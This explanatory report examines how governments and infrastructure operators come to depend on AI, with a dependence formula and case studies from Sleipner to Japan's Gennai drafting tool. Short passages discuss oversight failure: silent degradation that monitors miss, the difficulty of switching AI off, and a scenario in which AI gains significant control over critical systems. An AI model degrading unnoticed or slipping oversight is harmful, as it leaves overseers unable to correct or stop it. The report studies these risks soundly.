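# How far governments and critical infrastructure come to depend on AI for advice and engineering

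## What it means for a government or a power grid to depend on AI

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise evidence, draft briefings and propose decisions. Engineers use it to design plants and networks, write the documents that regulators require and program machines. Many of the newer tools are language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and can answer questions and write documents or code. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps with little human input. An organisation that has used AI tools for some years may find it hard to stop, because the old procedure has lapsed, staff who used it have left and newcomers have never followed it. The stakes are highest in critical infrastructure, which includes systems such as power, water, transport and communications whose failure would endanger the public.

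### How advice reaches a minister

In Britain, a government decision usually starts with a minister's goal, a problem passed up through the department, or an outside event. Officials then develop options and usually present them in a written "submission", according to *Making decisions in government*, a guide for new ministers from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The submission goes into the minister's red box of papers and gives the reason for the decision, several options with their risks and benefits, and a recommendation.

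The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) released its template for submissions to ministers in *Freedom of Information request 248/2011* (2011). The drafter had about 100 words to state the issue and two A4 pages to discuss it, so that a minister could read the discussion in under five minutes. Finance officials had to agree to anything with a significant cost, lawyers advised on legal implications, and the submission named the most senior official who had cleared it. For briefing packs, someone other than the drafter had to double-check the data. DWP also warned staff that anything they put in an annex would probably go unread.

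The minister then decides, sometimes after a meeting. If other departments have a stake, the minister may first ask the members of a cabinet committee in writing for their agreement. The papers stay on file as a record of the decision and its reasons. Officials supply the expertise, but the minister has to make a judgement from a very small part of what the department knows. David Davis, who ran the department for leaving the European Union from 2016 to 2018, complained to the Institute for Government about summaries of summaries, which he called "information control". Whoever writes the two pages has a good deal of influence, and the minister has to trust that a more junior official has read the rest.

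### How an engineered system comes into service

Engineers design a power station from a list of what it must do and what must never happen. They then have to persuade others to approve the design. In hazardous industries, they do this with a safety case. *Safety Case*, an entry in the British Ministry of Defence (MOD) glossary, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

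Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) rewrote its guidance on the subject in 2026. Inspectors who follow ONR's *Safety cases* look for a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim might be that the fuel will keep its radioactive products contained in normal operation and in foreseeable faults. The argument is the reasoning that supports the claim, and the evidence consists of calculations, test results and operating records. The case grows with the plant:

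- At early design it is mostly a statement of principles and intentions.
- Before construction it has to show that the detailed design meets the safety objectives.
- Before operation it has to show the same of the plant as built.
- During operation the owner keeps it up to date, and normally reviews it in full at least every ten years.

ONR expects an adequate case before a project moves from one stage to the next. Once the plant is running, operators manage it through control software, the programs that read sensors and operate pumps, valves, breakers and machines. Much of that software runs on industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs).

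ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) states that the company responsible for a plant writes and owns the safety case, while the regulator assesses it. The company may buy analysis from contractors, provided it has the technical ability to understand and act on it. The new guide extends this principle to AI. A safety case should disclose where AI drafted text, compiled arguments or contributed to the analysis, and the owner has to satisfy itself that the material is fit for purpose.

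Organisations could lose control of their safety cases long before language models existed. In 2006, 14 service personnel died when a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, criticised owners who routinely outsourced safety cases to consultants with little practical knowledge of the aircraft. Crews at the Nimrod's home base did not know that its original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at the contractor BAE Systems, gave full access to it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reprints his findings as a warning to inspectors.

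### Use, reliance and dependence

Use is the amount of work that passes through an AI system. Reliance is how far people act on the output without checking it independently. Dependence is the share of an organisation's work that would stop if it lost its AI. An official who has a language model summarise every file but still reads them all uses the model heavily and hardly relies on it. Control room operators who look at an AI forecast only once a day may still depend on it completely if they have no other forecast.

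A simple formula puts a number on dependence:

D = 1 − F/A

A is the work the organisation does in a week with AI. F, its fallback capacity, is the work it could still do in a week, to the needed standard, during the first month without AI. D is 0 if the organisation could still do all of that work without AI and 1 if it could do none of it.

Suppose an office that decides appeals had 20 staff before it adopted AI, each handling 3 files a week, for a total of 60. With AI they handle 100. If the AI disappeared they could go back to 60, so D = 1 − 60/100 = 0.4. Three years later the office still handles 100 files a week, and the AI does the same share of the work, but only 14 staff remain, and many have never taken a file from start to finish. Without AI they would manage 2.5 files each, or 35 a week, so D = 1 − 35/100 = 0.65. A survey of how much the office uses AI would show no change over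 those three years.

The office can no longer do 25 of its original 60 files a week by hand. It lost the capacity for 18 of them because six people left, and for the other 7 because of de-skilling, which is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work (a later section covers the evidence). Hiring six more people who work at the new, lower pace would bring the total only to 50. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, makes the general point that removing a system does not restore the human ability it displaced.

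D can also rise because the AI improves. If the office had kept its 20 practised staff and used better AI to reach 171 files a week, its D would again be about 0.65.

| The invented office | With AI (A) | Without AI (F) | D | Backlog after four weeks without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At adoption | 100 | 60 | 0.40 | 160 |
| Three years later, fewer and less practised staff | 100 | 35 | 0.65 | 260 |
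| Three years later, higher output, skills intact | 171 | 60 | 0.65 | 444 |

The backlogs assume that files keep arriving at the rate the office handles with AI. The office in the last row could still do everything it did before AI, but it would build up the largest backlog because the public would have come to expect the faster service. D is therefore hard to interpret without F and A. An office that refused AI would score 0 and decide 40 fewer appeals every week than the one in the first row, so a low D is not a goal in itself. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes "governable dependence" as the aim, meaning dependence that people can observe, that suits the role, and that preserves the abilities the role still requires. Those abilities differ from job to job.

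The one-month window suits an office that can let files pile up, but it is too long for a grid control room, where electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment. A control room that needed three days to revive its manual procedures would have no useful fallback, however good its average over the month. For a control room, F should cover the first hour, or the first few minutes. British financial regulators already require firms to set the longest disruption they could tolerate in each important service.

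*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) builds on those financial rules and sorts AI systems by what would happen if a firm lost them. A system is "substitutable" if another model or supplier could take over in acceptable time, "degradable" if the service could fall back on a manual process or simple fixed rules, and "irreducible" if the service would fail without it. The formula measures the loss of all AI, so it overstates the damage from losing one supplier when a second is ready. Fallbacks that exist only on paper can lead a firm to underestimate the damage. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has closed down the manual process or let it deteriorate. A fallback counts only if the firm has staffed it, kept those people competent and rehearsed the switch.

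*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause catastrophe, observes that an organisation can have the legal authority and the physical means to switch off an AI system and still find it hard to do so because its planned fallback would not work.

### What the formula leaves out

D measures how much work would stop, but not whether anyone would notice that the work was wrong. Noticing errors is part of human oversight, which is the ability of responsible people to understand, check, correct and stop an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the EU AI Act's oversight rule for high-risk systems, requires suppliers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's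 output when other evidence should raise doubt.

An organisation can have an excellent fallback and poor oversight. In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord during a depth test, before engineers had fitted the deck. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), two of whom had investigated the failure for the design firm, explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* that one wall gave way under the pressure of about 65 metres of water. With its safety margin, it should have withstood 105 metres. The design software had examined several thousand points on the structure and selected the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. It did not select the weak spot because it had badly underestimated the force at the ends of that wall, and a separate calculation had overestimated the wall's strength. Formal quality checks also missed the problem. *Lessons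 to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) likewise attributes the failure to an inaccurate computer analysis and an unfortunate arrangement of the steel reinforcement.

The firm did not need the software to design the replacement. Lost gas production was costing perhaps $1 million a day and repairing the programs would take time, so the engineers used the slide-rule methods of twenty years earlier. By the time new computer results arrived, they had finished the design and most of the structure had been built. The new base received its deck in April 1993, twenty months after the sinking. Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million. It came from an error that nobody at the firm caught, even though its engineers could do the work by hand.

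On 14 August 2003 the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electric utility, stalled shortly after 14:14. The rest of the system kept collecting valid data, and operators could have checked their screens one by one, but they did not know that the alarms had stopped. When a neighbouring company rang about a line that had tripped, an operator dismissed the report because his own tools did not show it. The utility's backup server took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Operators did not tell their computer staff about the alarm problem until 15:42. By then three major lines had failed, and a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario followed that afternoon.

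Grid operators in North America must now run a monitor, either within the main monitoring system or separate from it, that warns them if the alarm program fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), from the body that sets the continent's grid reliability standards, adds that a stall in the alarm program must not also stop the monitor. Such a monitor can detect that a program has stopped, but it is much harder to detect that a program's answers are getting worse when they still arrive on time and in the right format. Shelby calls this "silent degradation" and considers it the most important difference between AI failures and ordinary outages.

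### Calculators, autopilots and language models

Few offices could do their accounts without calculators or spreadsheets, but hardly anyone worries about this dependence, because arithmetic has one right answer, anyone can check a doubtful result by hand, and a calculator adds the same way every day. If one manufacturer closes, offices can also buy from another.

Autopilots are a closer comparison, and aviation has accepted them on conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) declared in 2017 that pilots' manual skills were necessary for safe flight, as Werfelman (2017) reported for the Flight Safety Foundation. It then issued guidance for airlines and training centres, *Flightpath Management* (2022). As the pilots' association AOPA reads it, the FAA is asking pilots to hand-fly departures, climbs, descents and approaches as well as landings, and to understand what the autopilot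 is doing. RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas, wants pilots trained to take over by hand when automation fails (*Manual Flight Operations*). Airlines use the autopilot for much of the flight, but they also pay for pilots to practise flying without it because it can fail.

Engineers who use software need a similar discipline. Collins and colleagues concluded from Sleipner that simple hand calculations can nearly always give the main design quantities, however complex the structure, and that engineers should always do them. This check works because the software computes a definite quantity, such as the force on a wall, which an engineer can estimate independently and compare with the software's result.

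When a language model drafts a minister's options or a section of a safety case, there is no such number to compare. Several drafts might be acceptable, and a bad one may be bad because it omits something, which only a reader who knows the subject can spot. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides government AI into five types, from rules that programmers write by hand to agents that act on their own. Officials can read the rules, and experts can inspect some simple statistical models. But a language model's explanation of its answer may sound authoritative without reflecting the real basis for that answer, so a reader cannot safely rely on it.

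The supplier also matters more, because an outside company usually trains a language model and often runs it on its own machines, which leaves the agency using it with only partial control. Shelby notes that a model reached over the internet may change version without notice, and that the same input may not produce the same output twice. Tests that an agency ran in March may not describe the system it is using in June. An agency can avoid unannounced changes by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but it then needs staff who can maintain it. AI agents act while they work, so a check on the finished product may come too late. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that agencies need ways to watch, limit and interrupt agents as they run.

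## How much AI governments use today and what forecasters expect

Official figures on AI in government mostly count tools, users and minutes saved. They help estimate A, the work an organisation does with AI, but provide very little information about F, the work it could still do without AI.

### American lists of AI uses

In 2020 the first Trump administration ordered US federal agencies to list the ways they use AI, and both later administrations have continued the lists. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared the lists for 2023 to 2025 in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than the year before and five times as many as in 2023. Clearer reporting instructions probably account for some of the growth, and nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025.

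Five large agencies supplied over half of the entries in each of the three years. In 2025 the average agency with more than 15,000 staff listed 211 uses, while 11 small agencies listed 60 in total. Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were pilots or still in preparation. If the same holds for the whole list, roughly 1,500 uses were in full service. Among systems in service for which agencies named the developer, outside contractors helped to build 72%, so many agencies would need a supplier's help to repair or replace what they run.

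The number of AI uses an agency lists is a poor guide to how much depends on them. Brookings' percentages imply that the Department of Justice listed about 315 uses and the Social Security Administration about 33. But the Social Security Administration pays benefits to tens of millions of people, and 17 of its entries support benefits processing or other services to the public. The count also rises whenever an agency starts a small pilot.

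The lists' closest measure of reliance is the "high-impact" label, which now applies when an AI's output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Agencies gave it to 445 uses in 2025, about 12% of the total. A similar label under the Biden administration also covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost the label, including FBI tools for sorting threats. In more than half of these cases, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The label therefore depends on each agency's view of how much its staff rely on a tool, and an agency may not notice that its staff have stopped checking the tool's output. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in service lacked some of the information that the White House budget office requires on testing, monitoring or appeals. The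 lists also omit any AI introduced by the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team.

### Trials with British civil servants

From October to December 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 officials in 12 organisations a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts a language model inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), its report on the trial, estimated that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. Users chose a range for their daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. The estimate therefore depends on how well users could guess how long their work would have taken without Copilot.

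Only 2% of the survey's roughly 7,100 respondents had not used Copilot at all, but Microsoft's data showed that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap suggests that keen users were more likely to reply, which would raise the average.

Even at face value, a saving of 26 minutes a day implies little dependence. An official who works 450 minutes a day with Copilot would need 476 minutes to do the same work without it, so D = 1 − 450/476, or about 0.05. This assumes that officials turn all the saved time into extra work and can still do the job the old way. The second assumption was safe in 2024, because earlier Copilot pilots had been tiny, so nearly everyone had worked without the tool until that autumn. Three months is also too short for departments to cut posts or for staff to lose much skill.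 In the survey, 63% thought their productivity would fall without Copilot and 82% did not want to go back to working without it. Those answers show that people liked the tool, but people can dislike losing a tool and still manage without it.

One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, studied its own 1,000 licence holders more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Staff kept a diary for a week, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If they did not use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. By this stricter method, Copilot still saved a little time on most kinds of task, and the most on written work, but scheduling meetings and generating images took longer. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft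 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reported that staff made slides more than seven minutes faster on average, but that the slides needed corrections.

The evaluators found no evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without a licence had not noticed any improvement. These findings are weak evidence that productivity did not rise, because only 32% of licence holders returned a diary, the evaluators interviewed just six colleagues outside the pilot, and the study had no proper comparison group.

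The diaries are also a rare record of what officials use a language model for. They contain 1,424 tasks. The most common was transcribing or summarising meetings (234), followed by writing emails (167). Drafting a report or briefing accounted for 114, or 8%, and summarising research for 45. Officials were therefore already using AI on the kind of paper that may reach a minister, though the diaries do not show how many of the 114 drafts reached one.

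### What managers do with AI

The FDA is a British trade union for managers and professionals in public service, including many of the people who write or clear advice to ministers. *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026), written for the Fabian Society, a left-wing think tank, surveyed 2,067 FDA members in August and September 2025. Of respondents, 63% had used AI themselves. Among those who had come across AI at work, nine-tenths mentioned only basic, personal use. They most often cited processing documents (75%), managing meetings (65%) and help with writing (55%). A quarter of the same group also mentioned specialised operational tools. That quarter and the nine-tenths add up to more than 100%, so "basic" must be a broad category.

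Only 18% of all respondents had introduced an AI tool that their colleagues then adopted. If one manager uses a chatbot to shorten an email, the team's procedure doesn't change and anyone can still follow it. Dependence grows faster once a team rebuilds its procedure around a tool, and in 2025 few of these managers had brought that about. The survey could not capture systems that a department had bought centrally and that managers never saw.

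It did find AI use that official lists would miss. One respondent admitted using AI on personal devices to pull evidence together because the approved tools were not good enough. If a department does not know its staff are using a tool, it cannot plan a fallback for it.

In the United States, Gallup found that public-sector employees used AI about as much as private-sector employees, especially in 2025. Yet fewer than 0.3% of public-sector job postings were for AI-related work. Staff can adopt AI quickly even if their employer has hardly anyone who could run or replace it.

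These figures are all old by AI standards. The British trials tested the late-2024 version of Copilot, and the union survey closed in September 2025. AI agents that can work alone for hours have become available since, so governments almost certainly use AI more now.

### What forecasters expect AI to be able to do

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the institute's survey from April and May, which asked, among other things, about artificial general intelligence. The institute defined this as a commercial system that can beat 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80%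 chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it arrives, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects powerful AI much sooner. One of its milestones is the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group uses this milestone to measure AI's ability, but it is also close to a definition of dependence. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in the summer, and was somewhat more confident in them because it had improved its model and evidence.

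The two groups' dates are more than twenty years apart, partly because AI could replace programmers well before it could do every other desk job. The institute's recent record suggests that its panel may underestimate how fast AI is improving. It had also asked the panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May that year, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

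### What forecasters expect governments to adopt

Gartner (2026) predicted in March that at least 80% of governments will use AI agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. Gartner sells research and advice to the heads of government IT departments, and its press release directs clients to a further report, so it gains if they worry about falling behind. It did not explain how it arrived at 80%. The release mentions a 2025 survey of 138 government respondents, but reports only their priorities and the obstacles they faced. The prediction is also weaker than it sounds, because as worded, a government would seem to count if one agency let an AI agent settle one type of routine request.

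Gartner (2025) had earlier made a prediction with a stricter threshold: by 2029, 60% of government agencies will use AI agents to automate over half of their transactions with citizens, up from less than 10% in 2025. An agency that did this and then closed its call centre would depend heavily on AI. Eighteen months before that, Gartner (2024) had predicted that fewer than 25% of government organisations would offer citizens services based on generative AI by 2027, because they feared public failure. The predictions cover different uses and could all come true, but Gartner had plainly become much more optimistic about adoption. A few governments have also set their own targets, including the United Arab Emirates, which has one for AI agents.

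Gartner also expects that by 2029, 70% of agencies will require explanations and human involvement in all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. Such a rule would keep officials formally in charge of a growing number of decisions, but it would not ensure that they had the time or knowledge to question those decisions.

Forecasts of how many working hours AI will assist are more modest. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027*, a question on a prediction market, quotes forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts made before November 2025. They expected generative AI to assist 4% of American working hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. These numbers cover the whole economy, and the institute did not ask about government separately. Both these forecasts and Gartner's could be right, because nearly every government could have an AI agent somewhere while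 its staff worked most of their hours without one.

The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) describes five possible futures without saying how likely they are. Officials and outside experts built them by combining six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes and how widely it is adopted. All five assume no new action by the British government, so that departments can test policies against them.

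| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | How people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Widely, but often with little access or autonomy |
| Open Frontier | The same | More widely, with many suppliers competing |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Humans stay involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Humans drop out of most tasks |
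| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Adoption races ahead, and AI gains significant control over critical systems |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 out of 5 for AI ability, but Slow Burn scores 1 for adoption and Open Frontier about 3. The difference in adoption is even clearer between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which have AI of similar ability. People still take part in most work in Augmented Growth, but have largely handed it over to AI in Transformation Economy, where an organisation would find it much harder to switch its AI off.

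The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, looked further ahead, asking about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Most respondents belonged to the council or to partner institutes. Of those who gave their details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older. The published results bear on who will supply governments with AI, but do not cover how much governments will use. About 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build the most advanced AI, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens. Few chose the middle of the scale. Age seems to have mattered, as 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32% of those 65 and over.

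A government could replace a supplier much more easily if it had dozens to choose from. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal's summary of the same survey, reports that 75% expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over the state. Only 5% thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep pace with AI.

### Why adoption can lag behind ability

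The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be used more. The Government Office for Science warns, however, that AI could be highly capable but little used if legal, organisational or cultural obstacles persist.

Slow budgeting is one such obstacle. Brookings points out that planning for a US federal budget starts a year and a half before the financial year, so agencies began planning in about April 2024 for the year starting in October 2025. According to METR figures quoted by the Government Office for Science, the best models at that time could complete software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, succeeding half the time. By February 2026, five months into that budget year, the figure was 12 hours, 180 times as long. An agency that had asked for money to suit the AI of 2024 was by then spending it when much more capable models existed. Software tasks are easier to test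 than most government work, so the gain in a typical office would have been smaller.

Buying or launching a tool also takes time. One British manager told Otto and Donaghy that just getting permission to request a purchase meant filling in a form and consulting three people, which took perhaps three months. Another said a useful internal tool had still not launched 18 months after it was created, partly because of the assessments that data protection law requires. Others could not get their existing computer systems to work together. In Gartner's survey, 31% of government respondents named old systems as a key obstacle to digital projects.

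Secrecy slows hiring and limits how governments use AI tools. Brookings found that hiring takes especially long for posts that need a security clearance, which makes it harder to recruit specialists who could adapt a tool for sensitive work. In the British Copilot trial, most organisations turned off the assistant's internet access, and worries about sensitive data reduced its benefits for some users.

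American national security staff give a similar account. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that respondents think military use of AI is limited mainly by staff knowledge, how data is organised and the speed of buying, rather than by the technology.

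Some of these delays shrink once a government has adopted a tool. A supplier can put a stronger model into an assistant that a department already pays for, and officials can start giving it harder work without a new budget or contract. Adoption may then come in jumps, with years of waiting followed by a rapid change in what the tools already under licence can do. The delays also preserve the government's ability to work without AI, because staff who are waiting for a tool keep doing the work themselves. Critics who think governments adopt AI too slowly would see the wait as a drawback.

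### Forecasts about senior advice and infrastructure

None of these forecasts gives a figure for the share of ministers' briefings that AI will draft, or for how often ministers will follow its recommendations. The national security survey comes closest. Its respondents named decision support and cyber defence together as the largest military opportunity, and 87% said that AI could turn scattered public data into usable insight for intelligence work. Some warned of "cognitive debt" as people hand judgement over to AI. On nuclear command, 62% saw automation bias under time pressure as a top risk. These answers reflect the hopes and fears of a small group of practitioners and are not predictions of how far presidents or ministers will come to rely on AI.

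The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public whether AI will make people better or worse at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. About 58% of experts expected an improvement. Among the public, 37% expected an improvement and 39% expected people to get worse. The question was about Americans in general, whose decisions are rarely like those a government minister makes. A workshop report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, lists the gradual displacement of humans from decision-making among the risks of adopting too much AI. It presents this as a danger to prepare for, and also lists the risk of decline from adopting too little.

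The forecasts for infrastructure concern accidents. In a survey from May and June, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

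The experts also gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happened at all, would come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 31% by 2035 and 15% by 2031. These figures cover every cause, including military systems and deliberate misuse, so the chance of a disaster from an infrastructure error alone must be lower, but the published summary does not report it separately.

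In February, Gartner (2026) made the bolder prediction that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The forecast covers AI in systems that sense and control physical equipment. Gartner gave no probability, so the outcome will show whether the prediction was right but not whether Gartner judged the odds well.

Neither organisation estimated how much of the design work AI will do on new power stations and grids, or how many engineers will still be able to check it. A design flaw can exist for years before it causes any damage, so a country could come to depend heavily on AI for design while there were still fewer accidents than forecast.

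## How AI enters the advice that ministers receive

Official figures do not show how many ministerial briefings AI helps to write, so the best evidence comes from individual cases. These cases involve AI at different stages between a question and a decision, starting before officials have written anything.

### Ministers who ask a chatbot themselves

In 2025 the magazine New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study by AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group based in Germany and Switzerland, reports that he asked seven questions. They included which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means, and why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. His department would normally brief him on the last of these,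 a policy question in his own field. The prompts don't show whether the answers changed anything he did.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often consulted ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, for example on what others had done about a problem. His office said he did not give the chatbots sensitive information.

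Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, reported much heavier use. He told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day with AI chatbots, mainly Anthropic's Claude. He gives the chatbot loose thoughts, asks it to put them in order and add two or three ideas, thinks about the result and tries again, usually for four or five rounds. AlgorithmWatch also cites a study by the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT as evidence that the country's ministers use chatbots to organise their ideas.

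A minister who seeks a second opinion can compare it with the first, which usually comes from officials. But if a minister works out an idea with a chatbot before asking the department for options, officials may unknowingly start from a problem that the chatbot helped to define.

### Officials who gather the evidence

Most of what reaches a minister starts with officials reading and summarising. Several governments have built their own chatbots to help with this. Britain's Redbox could summarise documents and set out information as a cabinet note. In summer 2025 it had over 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week, or about five each. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. The Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT licences for 2,500 staff.

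Departments did not depend on Redbox itself, because when it ended they could switch to other products that did much the same job. The switch does not show whether they could have managed without any chatbot, because they did not have to try.

Japanese officials have a tool for searching what ministers have told parliament. An official types an ordinary question, and the tool turns it into several sets of keywords, searches the parliamentary record, ranks the results by relevance and summarises the main points. In the Digital Agency's *Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026), an official demonstrates it by asking whether a baby's identity card needs a photograph. He then asks a broader question, about the main recent issues in civil service reform, and the tool picks out recruitment, pay and long working hours.

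An official can check the first answer against the rules in a minute, but only someone who knows the subject would notice a gap in the list of "main issues". The agency recommends the tool for both purposes and predicts that people who try it will not want to go back to ordinary search.

Staff also turn to chatbots when a text is nearly ready. In November 2026 the Mail on Sunday published photographs that appeared to show an aide to Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, consulting ChatGPT on a train to Cardiff, where Burnham was due to address the Welsh Labour party. The newspaper said the aide wanted ideas to make the speech more emotive. According to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, Downing Street replied that the aide had asked for comments on a finished draft and that the speech included none of ChatGPT's suggestions. Because the speech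 was for a party audience, the episode is also weak evidence about advice on government policy.

### Answers to parliament in Japan

Japan has gone further by building AI into a routine task of government. The Digital Agency runs Gennai, a collection of AI tools for civil servants. In April 2026 the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, told parliament that AI would help draft ministers' answers and that he wanted to be among the first to use it, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*. On 27 May he told the upper house that Gennai had also drafted the answer he was giving.

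Matsumoto was replying to Mizuho Umemura of the Sanseito party, who had asked how far AI had helped with that day's answer and warned against formulaic language. He said it was hard to quantify AI's share of the work. His staff draft with Gennai and check the facts, and he reviews and approves the result, as the South Korean news site Digital Today reported. He argued that faster drafting would give staff more time for checking, which would make answers less formulaic.

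The agency opened Gennai to about 100,000 officials two days later and aims to reach 180,000, according to its *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for "Government AI GENAI"* (2026). On 30 October it released a prototype specifically for parliamentary answers, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI*. The news site 日本時事新聞 reviewed the agency's documents and described each step in *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援 デジタル庁が源内で試行開始 来年1月の通常国会で本格提供* (2026).

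| Step | What the prototype does | What officials do |
|---|---|---|
| A member gives notice of a question | Picks out the main points and what the member wants to know | Receive the notice |
| Officials speak to the member | Suggests what to clarify about the question's purpose and background | Hold the conversation |
| Research | Searches and sorts past answers and other papers | Choose the papers to load into its library |
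| Drafting | Writes one or more drafts, following instructions on the speaker, the committee and the level of detail | Edit the draft |
| Checking | Suggests follow-up questions and looks for contradictions with past answers and reference papers | Check facts, wording and consistency with government policy |
| Clearance | Nothing | Agree the text with other ministries and approve it |

The agency warns officials not to adopt a draft unchanged, because the AI may invent plausible facts. Officials remain responsible for policy judgements, and the minister is responsible for the answer given in parliament.

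The government has a strong reason to want help. Its personnel bureau surveyed the period from 27 February to 7 April 2026, when parliament's budget committees were sitting. On an average committee day, officials could not start on the last answers until 18:28 and finished the whole set at 1:27 the next morning. The prototype may shorten those seven hours, but it can't make members submit questions earlier.

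It is too early to know whether the tool saves time. The agency recruited 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries and agencies to comment on the design, and about 80% of those who answered a survey after trying the prototype wanted to use it. The survey shows demand, but it doesn't show how long an answer takes with the tool, including the time to check the draft. Officials are trying it in real work during the autumn session of parliament, and the agency plans a full launch in January 2027.

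Officials can add finished answers to the library the tool uses for later drafts, which could make mistakes harder to find. If staff miss an error once, a later draft may repeat it, and the check for contradictions would not flag it because the draft and the earlier answer agree. Officials would have to consult a source outside the library to notice the error.

Gennai also depends on outside suppliers. In February 2026 its general chat tool offered three of Anthropic's Claude models and Amazon's Nova Lite, according to the Digital Agency's *源内で提供されるAIアプリ一覧（令和８年２月２０日時点）* (2026). The agency began trying Japanese models in July. Its *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026) quotes a plan the cabinet adopted that month to avoid excessive dependence on any one supplier or model.

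### Why Irish departments write their own answers

By contrast, Irish departments denied using AI to answer journalists or TDs (members of the lower house of parliament), according to an August report by Hosford (2026), *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*. Civil servants may use some AI tools, but not to generate answers. If staff follow this rule, people still write every answer, so this part of their work has a D of 0.

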